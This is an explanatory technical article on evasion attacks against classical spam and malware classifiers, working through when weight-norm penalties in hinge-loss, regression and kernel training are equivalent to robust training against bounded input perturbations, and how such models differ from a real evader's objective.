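# Regularised learning against evasion, and why a penalty does not match the attacker's objective

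## Detectors, evasion and penalised training

Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud-detection systems commonly rely on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into malicious and benign. Spammers and malware writers have a reason to study these classifiers and change what they send until it gets through, a practice security researchers call evasion. One family of defences adds a penalty to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is on the size of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or on its gradients. Designers usually use such penalties to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The case for using them against evasion rests on a mathematical result that, for some models, penalised training is equivalent to training against a worst-case disturbance of the data.

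### Evasion and poisoning

The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on classifiers by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by inserting or altering examples. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use.

A poisoner may, for instance, plant malicious training examples that all share an irrelevant feature. The classifier learns to treat that feature as a sign of malice, so it misses the real attack, which lacks it. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes this "red herring" attack but does not consider poisoning further, and neither does the rest of this account.

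Evasion needs no access to the training data. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's survey of the field, describes how spammers misspelt the words that filters looked for and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. From 2005 they put the text inside an attached image. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added random noise to the images. Real evasion is often no more sophisticated than this. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

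The usual response is to retrain the classifier on the new attacks. Li and Vorobeychik call this a weak solution because evasion tends to be quick, while retraining requires labelling many new examples. Researchers are therefore interested in training that gives the classifier some resistance before it is attacked.

### Linear detectors

A detector receives each input as a list of numbers, its features. In a spam filter a feature might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant *b*, called the bias:

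f(x) = w·x + b

The detector gives each input x a score f(x) and flags the input as malicious only when the score is above zero. Malicious inputs are labelled y = +1 and benign ones y = −1, as in Li and Vorobeychik.

The running example has four inputs with a single feature. The benign inputs are at −3 and −1, and the malicious ones are at +1 and +3. The feature might measure how many suspicious phrases a message contains, shifted so that zero falls in the middle. The score is f(x) = wx + b, and for positive w the detector flags every input above the threshold −b/w.

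With w = 1 and b = 0, the threshold is 0 and the detector classifies all four inputs correctly. With b = −2, the threshold moves to 2 and the detector misses the malicious input at +1. With b = +2, the threshold moves to −2 and the detector raises a false alarm on the benign input at −1. On real data the classes usually overlap, so no threshold avoids both errors, and lowering it to catch more attacks causes more false alarms. This trade-off is a problem for security applications, which, as NIST notes, need very low rates of both errors.

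### Why training does not simply count errors

Training chooses w and b using labelled examples. The general method, empirical risk minimisation, assigns a loss to each example and picks the w and b with the smallest total loss. For a detector, the obvious choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, so the total is the number of mistakes.

That total is very hard to minimise. A small change to a weight usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so an algorithm that improves the weights step by step has no slope to follow. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a linear detector that is right on slightly more than half of the examples is NP-hard, even when a very simple rule of the form "malicious if all of these features are present" fits the data almost perfectly.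 This means that no fast general method of any kind exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A detector that always gives the more common answer is already right on at least half of the examples.

In practice, then, training minimises a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the count of errors. The two that matter most here depend only on the product y·f(x), often called the margin, which is positive when the score has the correct sign:

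- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·f(x))
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which in work on neural networks usually goes by the name of cross-entropy

| y·f(x) | zero-one loss | hinge loss | logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |

Both surrogates are convex, so when the detector is linear, a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum of the total loss that is worse than the global minimum. The table shows two ways in which they differ from the error count. An input that the detector classifies correctly but with a low score still adds to the loss, and a mistake by a wide margin adds several times as much as a narrow one, although each counts as one error.

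*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) partly justifies replacing the error rate with a surrogate loss. It calls a loss classification-calibrated if, wherever one label is more probable than the other, minimising the expected loss gives a score with the sign of the more probable label. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition. If the designer could choose among all possible score functions, minimising the expected value of either loss would therefore also minimise the error rate.

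The guarantee applies when the detector can be any function, so it does not cover detectors restricted to be linear. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, constructed a one-dimensional data set on which every convex surrogate can go wrong. For example, suppose a detector f(x) = wx is trained on 100 inputs, with 45 malicious ones at +0.01, 45 benign ones at −0.01, 5 malicious ones at −1 and 5 benign ones at +1. The detector f(x) = x makes 10 mistakes. But unless w is huge, the 90 inputs near zero get scores near zero whatever the sign of w, so changing w has little effect on their hinge loss. The total hinge loss therefore depends mostly on how w fits the 10 outliers, and its minimiser is f(x) = −x, which makes 90 mistakes.

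The same paper shows that such failures occur only when inputs are crowded close to the threshold. If every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear detector with weights of size at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the inputs a margin of at least 1, then the hinge-loss minimiser errs on at most a fraction (B + 1)ν. In the data set above, B has to be 100, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. If the 90 crowded inputs are moved out to ±0.5, B falls to 2, the bound falls to 30%, and the minimiser makes only the 10 unavoidable mistakes. No convex loss can improve on the hinge guarantee by more than about a factor of two. The hinge loss is thus a sensible stand-in for the error count, but a detector can still have a high surrogate loss with few mistakes, or the reverse.

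### The weight penalty

A model with a low training loss can still perform badly on new data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a spam filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam. It makes no mistakes on those messages but is useless on new ones. This failure, called overfitting, occurs in less extreme forms whenever a model has enough freedom to fit coincidences in its training data.

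The standard remedy is to minimise the training loss plus a penalty:

Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the weights, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions square the norm. The usual explanation for the penalty does not involve an adversary. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) summarises it as follows: the penalty restricts the complexity of the classifier and so limits how far its error on new data can differ from its training error. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, showed that in linear networks a weight penalty removes components of the weight vector that play no part in solving the task and, at the right strength, also suppresses some of the effect of noise in the training targets.

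The designer chooses the strength of the penalty, and Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) argue in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* that this choice can be critical. (A linear support vector machine is a detector trained with the hinge loss and a weight penalty.) They observed that people commonly left it at a default value, often the one that restricted the model least.

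The penalty also depends on the choice of norm. For the weights w = (3, −4), the L1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 7, the L2 or Euclidean norm gives √(9 + 16) = 5, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value, 4. Zhu, Rosset and colleagues argue in *1-norm Support Vector Machines* that an L1 penalty may do better than the standard L2 penalty when many features are redundant noise.

Norms also measure how far someone has moved an input. If an input moves by δ, a linear score changes by w·δ. The largest change that a movement of size one can cause is the dual norm of w, so small weights make the score change slowly as the input moves. For w = (3, −4), a movement of Euclidean length 1 can change the score by at most 5. If each feature may move by up to 1, the largest change is 3 + 4 = 7. If the sizes of the movements may add up to at most 1, the largest change is 4, which comes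 from moving only the second feature. These cases illustrate that the L2 norm is its own dual and that L1 and L∞ are duals of each other.

### The penalised solution for four points

With a single weight, every norm is |w|, so the penalised objective for the running example is the summed hinge loss over the four inputs plus λ|w|.

Without a penalty, the example has no unique solution. The total loss is zero whenever w ≥ 1 and |b| ≤ w − 1. For example, the detector with w = 10 and b = 9 has zero loss, but its threshold is at −0.9, very close to the benign input at −1.

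Now let λ be positive. The four inputs are symmetric about zero, so if some pair (w, b) minimises the objective then (w, −b) does too, and by convexity the pair halfway between them, (w, 0), is at least as good. That allows b = 0. Negative values of w only make matters worse, and for w ≥ 0 the objective becomes

2·max(0, 1 − w) + 2·max(0, 1 − 3w) + λw

where the first term comes from the inputs at ±1 and the second from those at ±3. Between w = 0 and w = 1/3 both hinge terms are active and the objective has slope λ − 8. Between 1/3 and 1 only the inner inputs still incur a loss and the slope is λ − 2. Beyond 1 the hinge loss is zero and the slope is λ. The minimum lies where the slope turns from negative to positive:

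| Penalty strength | w | b | Scores at −3, −1, +1, +3 | Summed hinge loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ between 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| λ between 2 and 8 | 1/3 | 0 | −1, −1/3, 1/3, 1 | 4/3 | 0 |

When λ is above 8, the penalty outweighs everything else, so w falls to zero and the detector gives every input the same score. At exactly λ = 2, every w from 1/3 to 1 does equally well.

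As Krogh and Hertz would predict, the weaker penalty selects w = 1, the smallest weight that fits the data perfectly. The stronger penalty gives a smaller weight but leaves some hinge loss on the two inner inputs. Moving an input by one unit then changes the score by 1/3 instead of 1. Both penalties put the threshold at 0, midway between the classes.

Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a norm penalty on a hinge-loss classifier is equivalent to training against the worst disturbance of the training inputs within a fixed budget. They mention spam senders who manipulate messages to avoid correct classification as one reason for wanting such protection. Spam senders change their messages with a purpose, though, which raises the question of whether a penalty that guards against disturbance also guards against someone trying to evade detection.

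## What attack a weight penalty protects against

Robust optimisation means choosing the model with the lowest loss under the worst disturbance in a stated set, and different sets lead to different training problems. A weight penalty protects exactly against an attack if penalised training is the same problem as training against the worst disturbance the attack allows. For the hinge loss, Xu and colleagues found sets of disturbances for which the two problems are the same.

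### The theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor

Take m training inputs x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ. An imagined attacker moves each input xᵢ by some δᵢ and leaves its label alone. The attacker has a pooled budget, a single limit c on the total movement of all the training inputs together:

‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c

Within this budget the attacker makes the summed hinge loss as large as possible, and the learner chooses w and b knowing this:

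minimise over w, b the maximum over δ₁, …, δₘ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ))

This is a loss-maximising attacker, who gains exactly what the learner loses. The theorem requires the training data to be non-separable, meaning that no linear detector classifies every training input correctly. In that case the problem above is equivalent to

minimise over w, b the sum Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, the maximum of w·δ over all movements with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The strength of the penalty, λ in the earlier formula, is the attacker's budget c. The two expressions are equal for every choice of w and b, so the two problems have the same solutions as well as the same minimum.

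Apart from non-separability, the theorem assumes a linear detector and the hinge loss. It also assumes that the attacker can move benign inputs as well as malicious ones, in any direction and by any fraction of a unit. Xu and colleagues proved the same equality for an attacker who may move only one input, by up to c, and for every set of disturbances that contains all of that attacker's moves and stays within the full pooled budget.

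Support vector machines usually penalise the square of the norm. Xu and colleagues note that this makes little difference, because each strength of the squared penalty corresponds to some strength of the plain one. If training with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖*² produces the weights ŵ, then ŵ also solves the problem with the plain penalty c‖w‖*, where c = λ‖ŵ‖*. Because c depends on ŵ, the designer learns the size of the matching attack only after training.

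### Why the attacker moves a single input

The proof fixes a detector and bounds the damage from both sides.

Moving xᵢ by δᵢ changes its score by w·δᵢ, which is at most ‖w‖*‖δᵢ‖ in size. The hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so the loss on that input rises by at most ‖w‖*‖δᵢ‖. The total rise over all inputs is therefore at most c‖w‖*, however the attacker divides the budget c.

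The attacker can achieve this maximum. Since the data are non-separable, at least one input has a margin of zero or less. This input lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, where each unit of lost margin adds one unit of loss. The attacker uses the whole budget to move this input in the direction that lowers its margin fastest. The margin falls by c‖w‖* and the loss rises by the same amount, so the worst-case loss is exactly the original loss plus c‖w‖*.

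Adding a fifth input, a benign one at +2 between the malicious ones at +1 and +3, makes the running example non-separable. With w = 1 and b = 0, it has a score of 2 and a hinge loss of 3, while the other four inputs have no loss. An attacker with c = 0.25 can move it to 2.25, which raises the total loss by exactly c|w|, from 3 to 3.25. Moving the malicious input at +1 down to 0.75 would add the same amount. Neither move changes any of the detector's decisions.

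### When the training data are separable

Without the fifth input, the equality can fail. With c still at 0.25, the detector with w = 2 and b = 0 gives the four inputs scores of −6, −2, 2 and 6. If the attacker uses the whole budget on the malicious input at +1, its score falls from 2 to 1.5. That is still above 1, where the hinge loss is zero, so the worst-case loss is 0. The penalised objective for the same detector is 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Its minimum over all detectors is 0.25, at w = 1 and b = 0, whereas the robust problem's minimum is 0.

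The solutions differ too. The robust total is zero for every detector with |b| ≤ 0.75w − 1, so its threshold can be anywhere between −0.75 and 0.75. This excludes the detector with w = 10 and b = 9 from the previous section, whose threshold at −0.9 leaves the benign input at −1 within the attacker's reach. The remaining detectors are equally good solutions to the robust problem, whether their thresholds are near the middle or just over 0.25 from an input, but the penalty selects the one with its threshold in the middle.

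In this case the penalty protects against more movement than the stated budget requires. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates a result from robust optimisation that explains why. For separable data, finding the linear detector that tolerates the largest movement of every input is equivalent to finding the one with the smallest ‖w‖* among those with all margins at least 1. In the example, that detector has w = 1 and b = 0 and tolerates any movement of less than one unit. It is the same detector that the weaker penalty selected in the previous section.

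Faghri and colleagues also show that some training algorithms find such a detector without a penalty. They consider linear detectors with no bias term, trained on separable data with the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)). Ordinary gradient descent turns the weights towards the detector most robust to Euclidean movements. A version that uses only the sign of each gradient component does the same for movements limited in the L1 norm, and a version that changes one weight at a time does it for the L∞ norm.

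The penalised objective is never smaller than the worst-case loss, even for separable data, because the first half of the proof did not use non-separability. Suppose a designer can pair m new inputs with the m training inputs, matching labels, so that the distances within the pairs add up to at most c. The new inputs then count as a disturbed copy of the training set, so their total hinge loss is at most the penalised objective. Since every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, the number of mistakes is also at most the objective. For c = 0.25 and w = 1 the objective is 0.25, so the detector makes no mistakes on the new inputs. The limit c has to cover ordinary differences between old and new messages as well as any changes an evader makes.

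Xu and colleagues suggest setting c from what the designer knows about the disturbance. If only the distribution of its total size is known, the designer can choose c so that the total has only a small probability of exceeding it. The penalised objective then bounds the loss except with that probability. They also propose splitting the training data in two and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, which gives an estimate of both the direction and the amount of movement. That estimate would describe natural variation, though, since an evader may not yet have made any changes to observe.

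### A separate budget for each input

With an individual budget, the attacker may move every input by up to ε, whatever happens to the others. The problem then splits into one maximisation for each input. The worst movement lowers the margin by ε‖w‖*, and the hinge loss never decreases as the margin falls, so the worst-case total is

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*)

The penalty is now inside the hinge. This formula holds whether or not the data are separable. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) shows that it also extends beyond the hinge loss. For any continuous convex loss that never increases with the margin, replacing y·f(x) with y·f(x) − ε‖w‖* gives the worst case. With the logistic loss, for example, each input contributes log(1 + e^(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖*)).

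An input with a large enough margin adds nothing to the loss when the penalty is inside the hinge, but a penalty outside the hinge applies whatever the margin. At w = 1 and b = 0 with ε = 0.25, the two inner inputs of the running example each have a worst-case loss of 0.25 and the outer two have none, for a total of 0.5. Adding 0.25 outside the hinge for each of the four inputs gives a total of 1.0.

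The table compares the totals for several detectors with b = 0. The two penalised columns are the hinge loss plus 0.25w, which matches the pooled budget, and the hinge loss plus 4 × 0.25w, which counts the penalty once for each of the four inputs.

| w | Hinge loss | Worst case, pooled budget of 0.25 | Hinge loss + 0.25w | Worst case, 0.25 for each input | Hinge loss + w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
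| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |

At w = 1/3 no input has a margin above 1, so each one pays the full ε‖w‖* and the inside and outside totals agree. In general, with m training inputs,

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*) ≤ Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + mε‖w‖*

An outside penalty of strength mε is therefore always an upper bound on the individual-budget loss, but a weaker penalty may not be. If k of the inputs have margins of 1 or less, the outside penalty must have strength at least kε to be an upper bound for that detector. At w = 1 both inner inputs have a margin of exactly 1, so k = 2 and the required strength is 0.5. The penalty of 0.25 gives a total of 0.25, below the true worst case of 0.50.

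The factor m matters when a designer interprets λ. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training messages and minimises the summed hinge loss plus 1·‖w‖*. The guarantee covers a total movement of 1, such as one message moving by 1 or every message moving by 0.0001. Guaranteeing protection against a movement of 1 in every message might require a penalty 10,000 times stronger. If the software minimises the average loss instead, the averaging already accounts for this factor and the penalty strength is ε.

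The two kinds of budget are easy to confuse. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) summarises the theorem as one about an adversary who can move points within a ball of fixed radius. That describes an individual budget, although the formula later in the thesis correctly uses the pooled budget.

Xu and colleagues regard individual budgets as too conservative because they allow every input to suffer its worst disturbance at once. They mention earlier work in which a norm-penalised classifier often did better than one trained against individual budgets when the disturbance was neutral noise. Their objection is reasonable for measurement error, which rarely pushes every input in the most harmful direction. It is weaker for spam, because each sender can alter a message regardless of how much other senders have altered theirs.

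Training with the penalty inside the hinge does not make every input safe either, because the objective is still a sum over inputs. Faghri and colleagues point out that such a sum can be lower for a detector that gets one input wrong and the rest right with high confidence than for one that gets them all right by a small margin.

### Which norm goes with which movement

For the weights w = (3, −4) of the previous section, the best way to lower the score depends on how the budget measures movement:

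| Limit on the movement | Movement that lowers the score most | Fall in the score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2: Euclidean length at most 1 | (−0.6, +0.8) | 5 | L2 norm |
| L∞: each feature moves by at most 1 | (−1, +1) | 7 | L1 norm |
| L1: movements add up to at most 1 | (0, +1) | 4 | L∞ norm |

Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker moves every feature by the full amount, in whichever direction lowers the score. Under an L1 limit, the attacker moves only the feature with the largest weight. An L∞ penalty on the weights keeps that largest weight small, so the detector has to rely on many features.

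A penalty in the wrong norm still gives some protection, but the guarantee can become very weak. If a detector has d features, the L1 norm of its weights can be as much as √d times their L2 norm. For 10,000 features of equal weight the factor is 100, so an attacker who moves every feature by 0.01 can lower the score as much as one who is limited to a total Euclidean distance of 1. Ribeiro and colleagues derived an upper bound on the effect of attacks limited in the L∞ norm on linear regression models with the smallest L2 norm, and this bound also grows with the square root of the number of features.

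The choice of units matters for a similar reason. An L2 penalty treats a one-unit change as equally easy in every feature. Practitioners commonly rescale the features so that they all vary by about the same amount, which Xu and colleagues interpret as assuming that features with more natural variation also have larger disturbances. For an evader, the relevant quantity is how hard each feature is to change. Experiments have tested whether matching the norm to the attack helps in practice.

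### The same relation in linear regression

In linear regression the model predicts a number y by x·β, where β holds the weights, and the usual loss is the squared error. If an attacker may move each input by up to δ, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst-case loss on an input is

(|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖*)²

With squared error, as with the hinge, an individual budget puts the penalty inside the loss, which becomes (|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖*)². Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error plus 2δ|y − x·β|‖β‖* plus δ²‖β‖*². Because of the middle term, the same weights add more to the loss on inputs that the model predicts badly. The penalties in the standard methods, lasso and ridge regression, do not depend on the errors. Lasso adds a multiple of the L1 norm of the weights, and ridge adds a multiple of the squared L2 norm.

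The solutions are still often close. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on a data set of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each. As they varied the strength of the attack or penalty, training against L∞ attacks gave almost the same weights as lasso. They proved that the solutions are identical, for suitably matched strengths, when the inputs are centred, the outputs are positive and the weights are small enough. More generally, the solutions match approximately when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

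The differences are clearest when the model has more features than data points and can fit the training data perfectly. Take a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1. Ridge regression minimises (1 − β)² + λβ², which gives β = 1/(1 + λ), so any penalty shrinks the weight. Training against attacks minimises |1 − β| + δ|β|, which gives β = 1, a perfect fit with no shrinkage, for δ below 1 and β = 0 for δ above 1. Ribeiro and colleagues proved more generally that, up to a threshold that can be calculated from the data, training against attacks gives exactly the perfectly fitting model with the smallest norm, whereas ridge and lasso approach such a model only as their penalties go to zero. In their simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, training against attacks switched abruptly to a perfect fit at the predicted threshold.

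Regression can also have an exact penalty outside the loss, but with a different budget. In earlier work, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor limited the total movement of each feature across the whole data set, instead of the movement of each input. The robust problem then becomes the square-root lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the root of the summed squared errors. Like the pooled budget for the hinge, this budget lets the attacker move one input further by moving another less.

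The distinction disappears for the absolute error |y − x·β|. Its worst case under an individual budget is |y − x·β| + δ‖β‖*, where the penalty is already outside the loss. The absolute error has the same steepness everywhere except at zero, and the attacker can always choose the direction that increases it, so every input contributes the same extra amount. The hinge loss, by contrast, has a flat part where moving an input may not increase the loss.

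### Attackers who change the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation treats the training data as a probability distribution and lets the attacker replace it with any other distribution within some distance. This is often the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The order-1 form is the smallest average distance that the probability has to move. A limit on this average is a pooled budget divided by the number of inputs, except that the attacker can now move only part of an input's probability.

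*Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* (2025) restates a 2022 theorem by Wu and colleagues for this attacker. For a linear model and a convex loss with maximum slope L, the worst-case expected loss within distance ρ is the average training loss plus Lρ‖w‖*. The hinge and logistic losses have L = 1. The penalty is the same as in Xu and colleagues' formula, and is also added outside the loss, but this theorem does not require non-separable data.

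A distributional attacker can cause more loss than one with a pooled budget because it can split inputs. In the earlier example with w = 2 and b = 0, a pooled budget of 0.25 over four inputs caused no loss. That budget is equivalent to an average movement of ρ = 0.0625. With the same average movement, a distributional attacker can take 1% of the total probability from the malicious input at +1 and move it 6.25 units to −5.25, where the score is −10.5 and the hinge loss is 11.5. This adds 0.115 to the average loss. Moving a smaller share further brings the increase arbitrarily close to 0.125, which equals ρ|w|.

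The exact equality therefore depends on an attacker who can move a tiny share of the inputs an enormous distance. If the features have a limited range, for example if each is 0 or 1, the attacker cannot do this, and the penalty may be only an upper bound.

Higher orders of the Wasserstein distance put more weight on long movements, and in the limit of infinite order only the longest movement counts. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) explain in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* that training against an individual budget is the same as distributionally robust training with this limiting distance. Pooled and individual budgets are thus two ends of one family. Exact penalties outside the loss are common for pooled budgets and rare for the rest of the family.

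*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) illustrates how rarely a worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty. Quantile regression predicts, for example, the value that 90% of outcomes stay below. It uses the check loss, which weights errors differently depending on whether the prediction is too high or too low. For Wasserstein distances of order above 1, the worst-case check loss generally equals the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty only after the learner has also chosen the best intercept, the regression counterpart of the bias b. According to the paper, no other convex loss has this property for these orders.

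*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) notes that an exact penalty form does not generally exist outside linear models. There is still a connection to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Wang and colleagues also find this connection in a version of the problem that discourages the attacker from concentrating each input's movement on a single point. As the allowed movement shrinks, their objective approaches the ordinary loss plus a penalty on either the size or the variability of this gradient, depending on how strongly they discourage concentration. For a linear detector with the hinge loss, the gradient has size ‖w‖* when the margin is below 1 and is zero when the margin is above 1. A penalty on its size therefore applies only to inputs with a margin below 1, much like the penalty inside the hinge.

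### Kernel detectors

A kernel machine is a linear detector that works on a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x) computed from the input. The kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the dot product of two such lists without writing them out. The boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs can be curved, unlike that of a linear detector on the original features.

Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel machines, but the attacker there moves φ(x) instead of x. The requirement that the training data be non-separable also becomes a serious restriction, because some popular kernels, including the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), always make the data separable in the feature space. With those kernels, the penalised objective is only guaranteed to be an upper bound.

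Moving the input changes φ(x) by a limited amount, so protection in the feature space carries over to the input. With a Gaussian kernel, an input movement of length r changes φ(x) by √(2 − 2e^(−γr²)). For γ = 1, a feature-space budget of 0.142 is enough to cover every input movement up to 0.1. However, a feature-space attacker with this budget can also reach points that are not φ(x) for any input x, so the detector gives up some accuracy to guard against attacks that no one can carry out.

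Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, accepted this extra caution because it makes training much easier. Finding the worst input movement is generally intractable for a kernel machine, while the worst feature-space movement has a simple formula. For regression with squared error, the worst-case loss on each input is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the weights in the feature space. They compared training on this loss with kernel ridge regression, which adds λ‖f‖² outside the loss. The table gives some of their results on the Abalone data set, measured by R². An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

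| Training | No attack | L2 attack of size 0.1 | L∞ attack of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space attack, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With its default budget, feature-space training matched ridge regression on clean data and did considerably better under attack. The larger budget gave the best result under the stronger attack but greatly reduced accuracy on clean data. This comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the penalty inside the loss, because cross-validation set the ridge penalty to the strength that worked best on unaltered data. A stronger ridge penalty might have narrowed the gap. Training directly against input movements did little better than ridge regression under these attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the harder optimisation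 problem.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call feature-space training based on the bound of Xu and colleagues "often over-conservative" and describe training kernel machines against input movements as an open problem. For two-class problems, they propose a convex approximation that adds a penalty on the gradient of f at each training input. The approximation relies on the movements being small and on an upper bound for the slope of the loss, so it is not an exact equivalence either.

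Yadav and colleagues also tested how much the ordinary weight penalty matters, mostly on small images. Changing the strength of the ridge penalty had little effect on robustness except at much larger values, where robustness improved but accuracy on unaltered images fell. A narrower kernel, which lets the detector vary over shorter distances, increased robustness. The choice of loss and training procedure also seems to matter. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 40/255 of its range. Under these attacks, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for Gaussian kernel ridge regression. However, the logistic version was less accurate than almost all the other models on unaltered images. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks were developed for neural networks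 and could make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

The ridge penalty's weak effect is less surprising given that these models fit their training data almost perfectly. A perfect fit is also possible in the four-point example, and there the detector is the same for every λ strictly between 0 and 2, even though the pooled budget in the theorem grows in proportion to λ.

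## What an evader wants

The loss-maximising attacker of the previous section gains from every unit of loss, on any input. A spammer gains when a message reaches an inbox and still sells something, so the score matters to the spammer only because it determines whether the filter flags the message. Researchers have formalised this aim in several ways, which differ mainly in what an evader does after getting under the threshold and what happens when it can't get under.

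### The cheapest change that passes

Biggio and Roli date the study of such attacks to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats detection as a game where each side has its own payoffs. The evader can alter malicious inputs but not benign ones. Changing x to x′ gives the evader the payoff

U(decision on x′) − W(x, x′)

where U is higher when the detector misses the input and W adds up the costs of changing each feature. Let G be the difference in U between a miss and a detection. If the detector flags x, the evader looks for the cheapest x′ that passes and switches to it if the cost is below G. Otherwise the evader leaves x alone. G therefore works as a budget. As Dalvi and colleagues put it, a spammer will not alter emails to the point where they no longer help sell the product.

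The experiment used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, a linear detector whose weights come from how often each word occurs in each class. It missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. The evader then added words to the spam, gaining 20 points for each message the filter missed and losing 1 point for each added word, and the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate exactly this evader missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. When the evader replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the redesigned one missed 164.

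The redesigned filter benefited from information about the evader's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues concede that a defender is unlikely to have this information in practice, and a later review, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), calls the assumption unrealistic for security.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, left out the gain G. Their evader minimises

a(x′) = Σ aⱼ|x′ⱼ − xⱼ|

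over all inputs that pass. Here x is the evader's preferred input, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and aⱼ is the cost of changing feature j by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words.

If the features are continuous and the detector is linear, the evader needs to change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |wⱼ|/aⱼ. For example, with weights (3, −4) and an input that scores 6, the evader can bring the score to 0 by raising the second feature by 1.5 or lowering the first by 2. If both features cost 1 per unit, the evader raises the second. If the second costs 2 per unit, raising it costs 3 and lowering the first costs 2, so the evader changes the first even though its weight is smaller.

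When features can only be 0 or 1, the evader may have to change many of them. Lowd and Meek simulated spammers who altered words in a message and used a test account to see whether the filter blocked it. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a list of 23,000 English words, the spammers changed a median of 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past maximum entropy. These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first word that affected the decision (16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy).

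### The lowest score within a budget

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, swapped the roles of score and cost. Their evader solves

minimise f(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance that stands for effort. They argue that an input that only just passes is a poor choice, because the designer can catch it by moving the threshold slightly. This evader keeps going after crossing the threshold.

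An evader lowers a linear detector's score by d_max‖w‖*. A loss-maximising attacker with an individual budget would lower a malicious input's score by the same amount, for any loss that never increases with the margin. The two attackers can therefore coincide exactly on malicious inputs.

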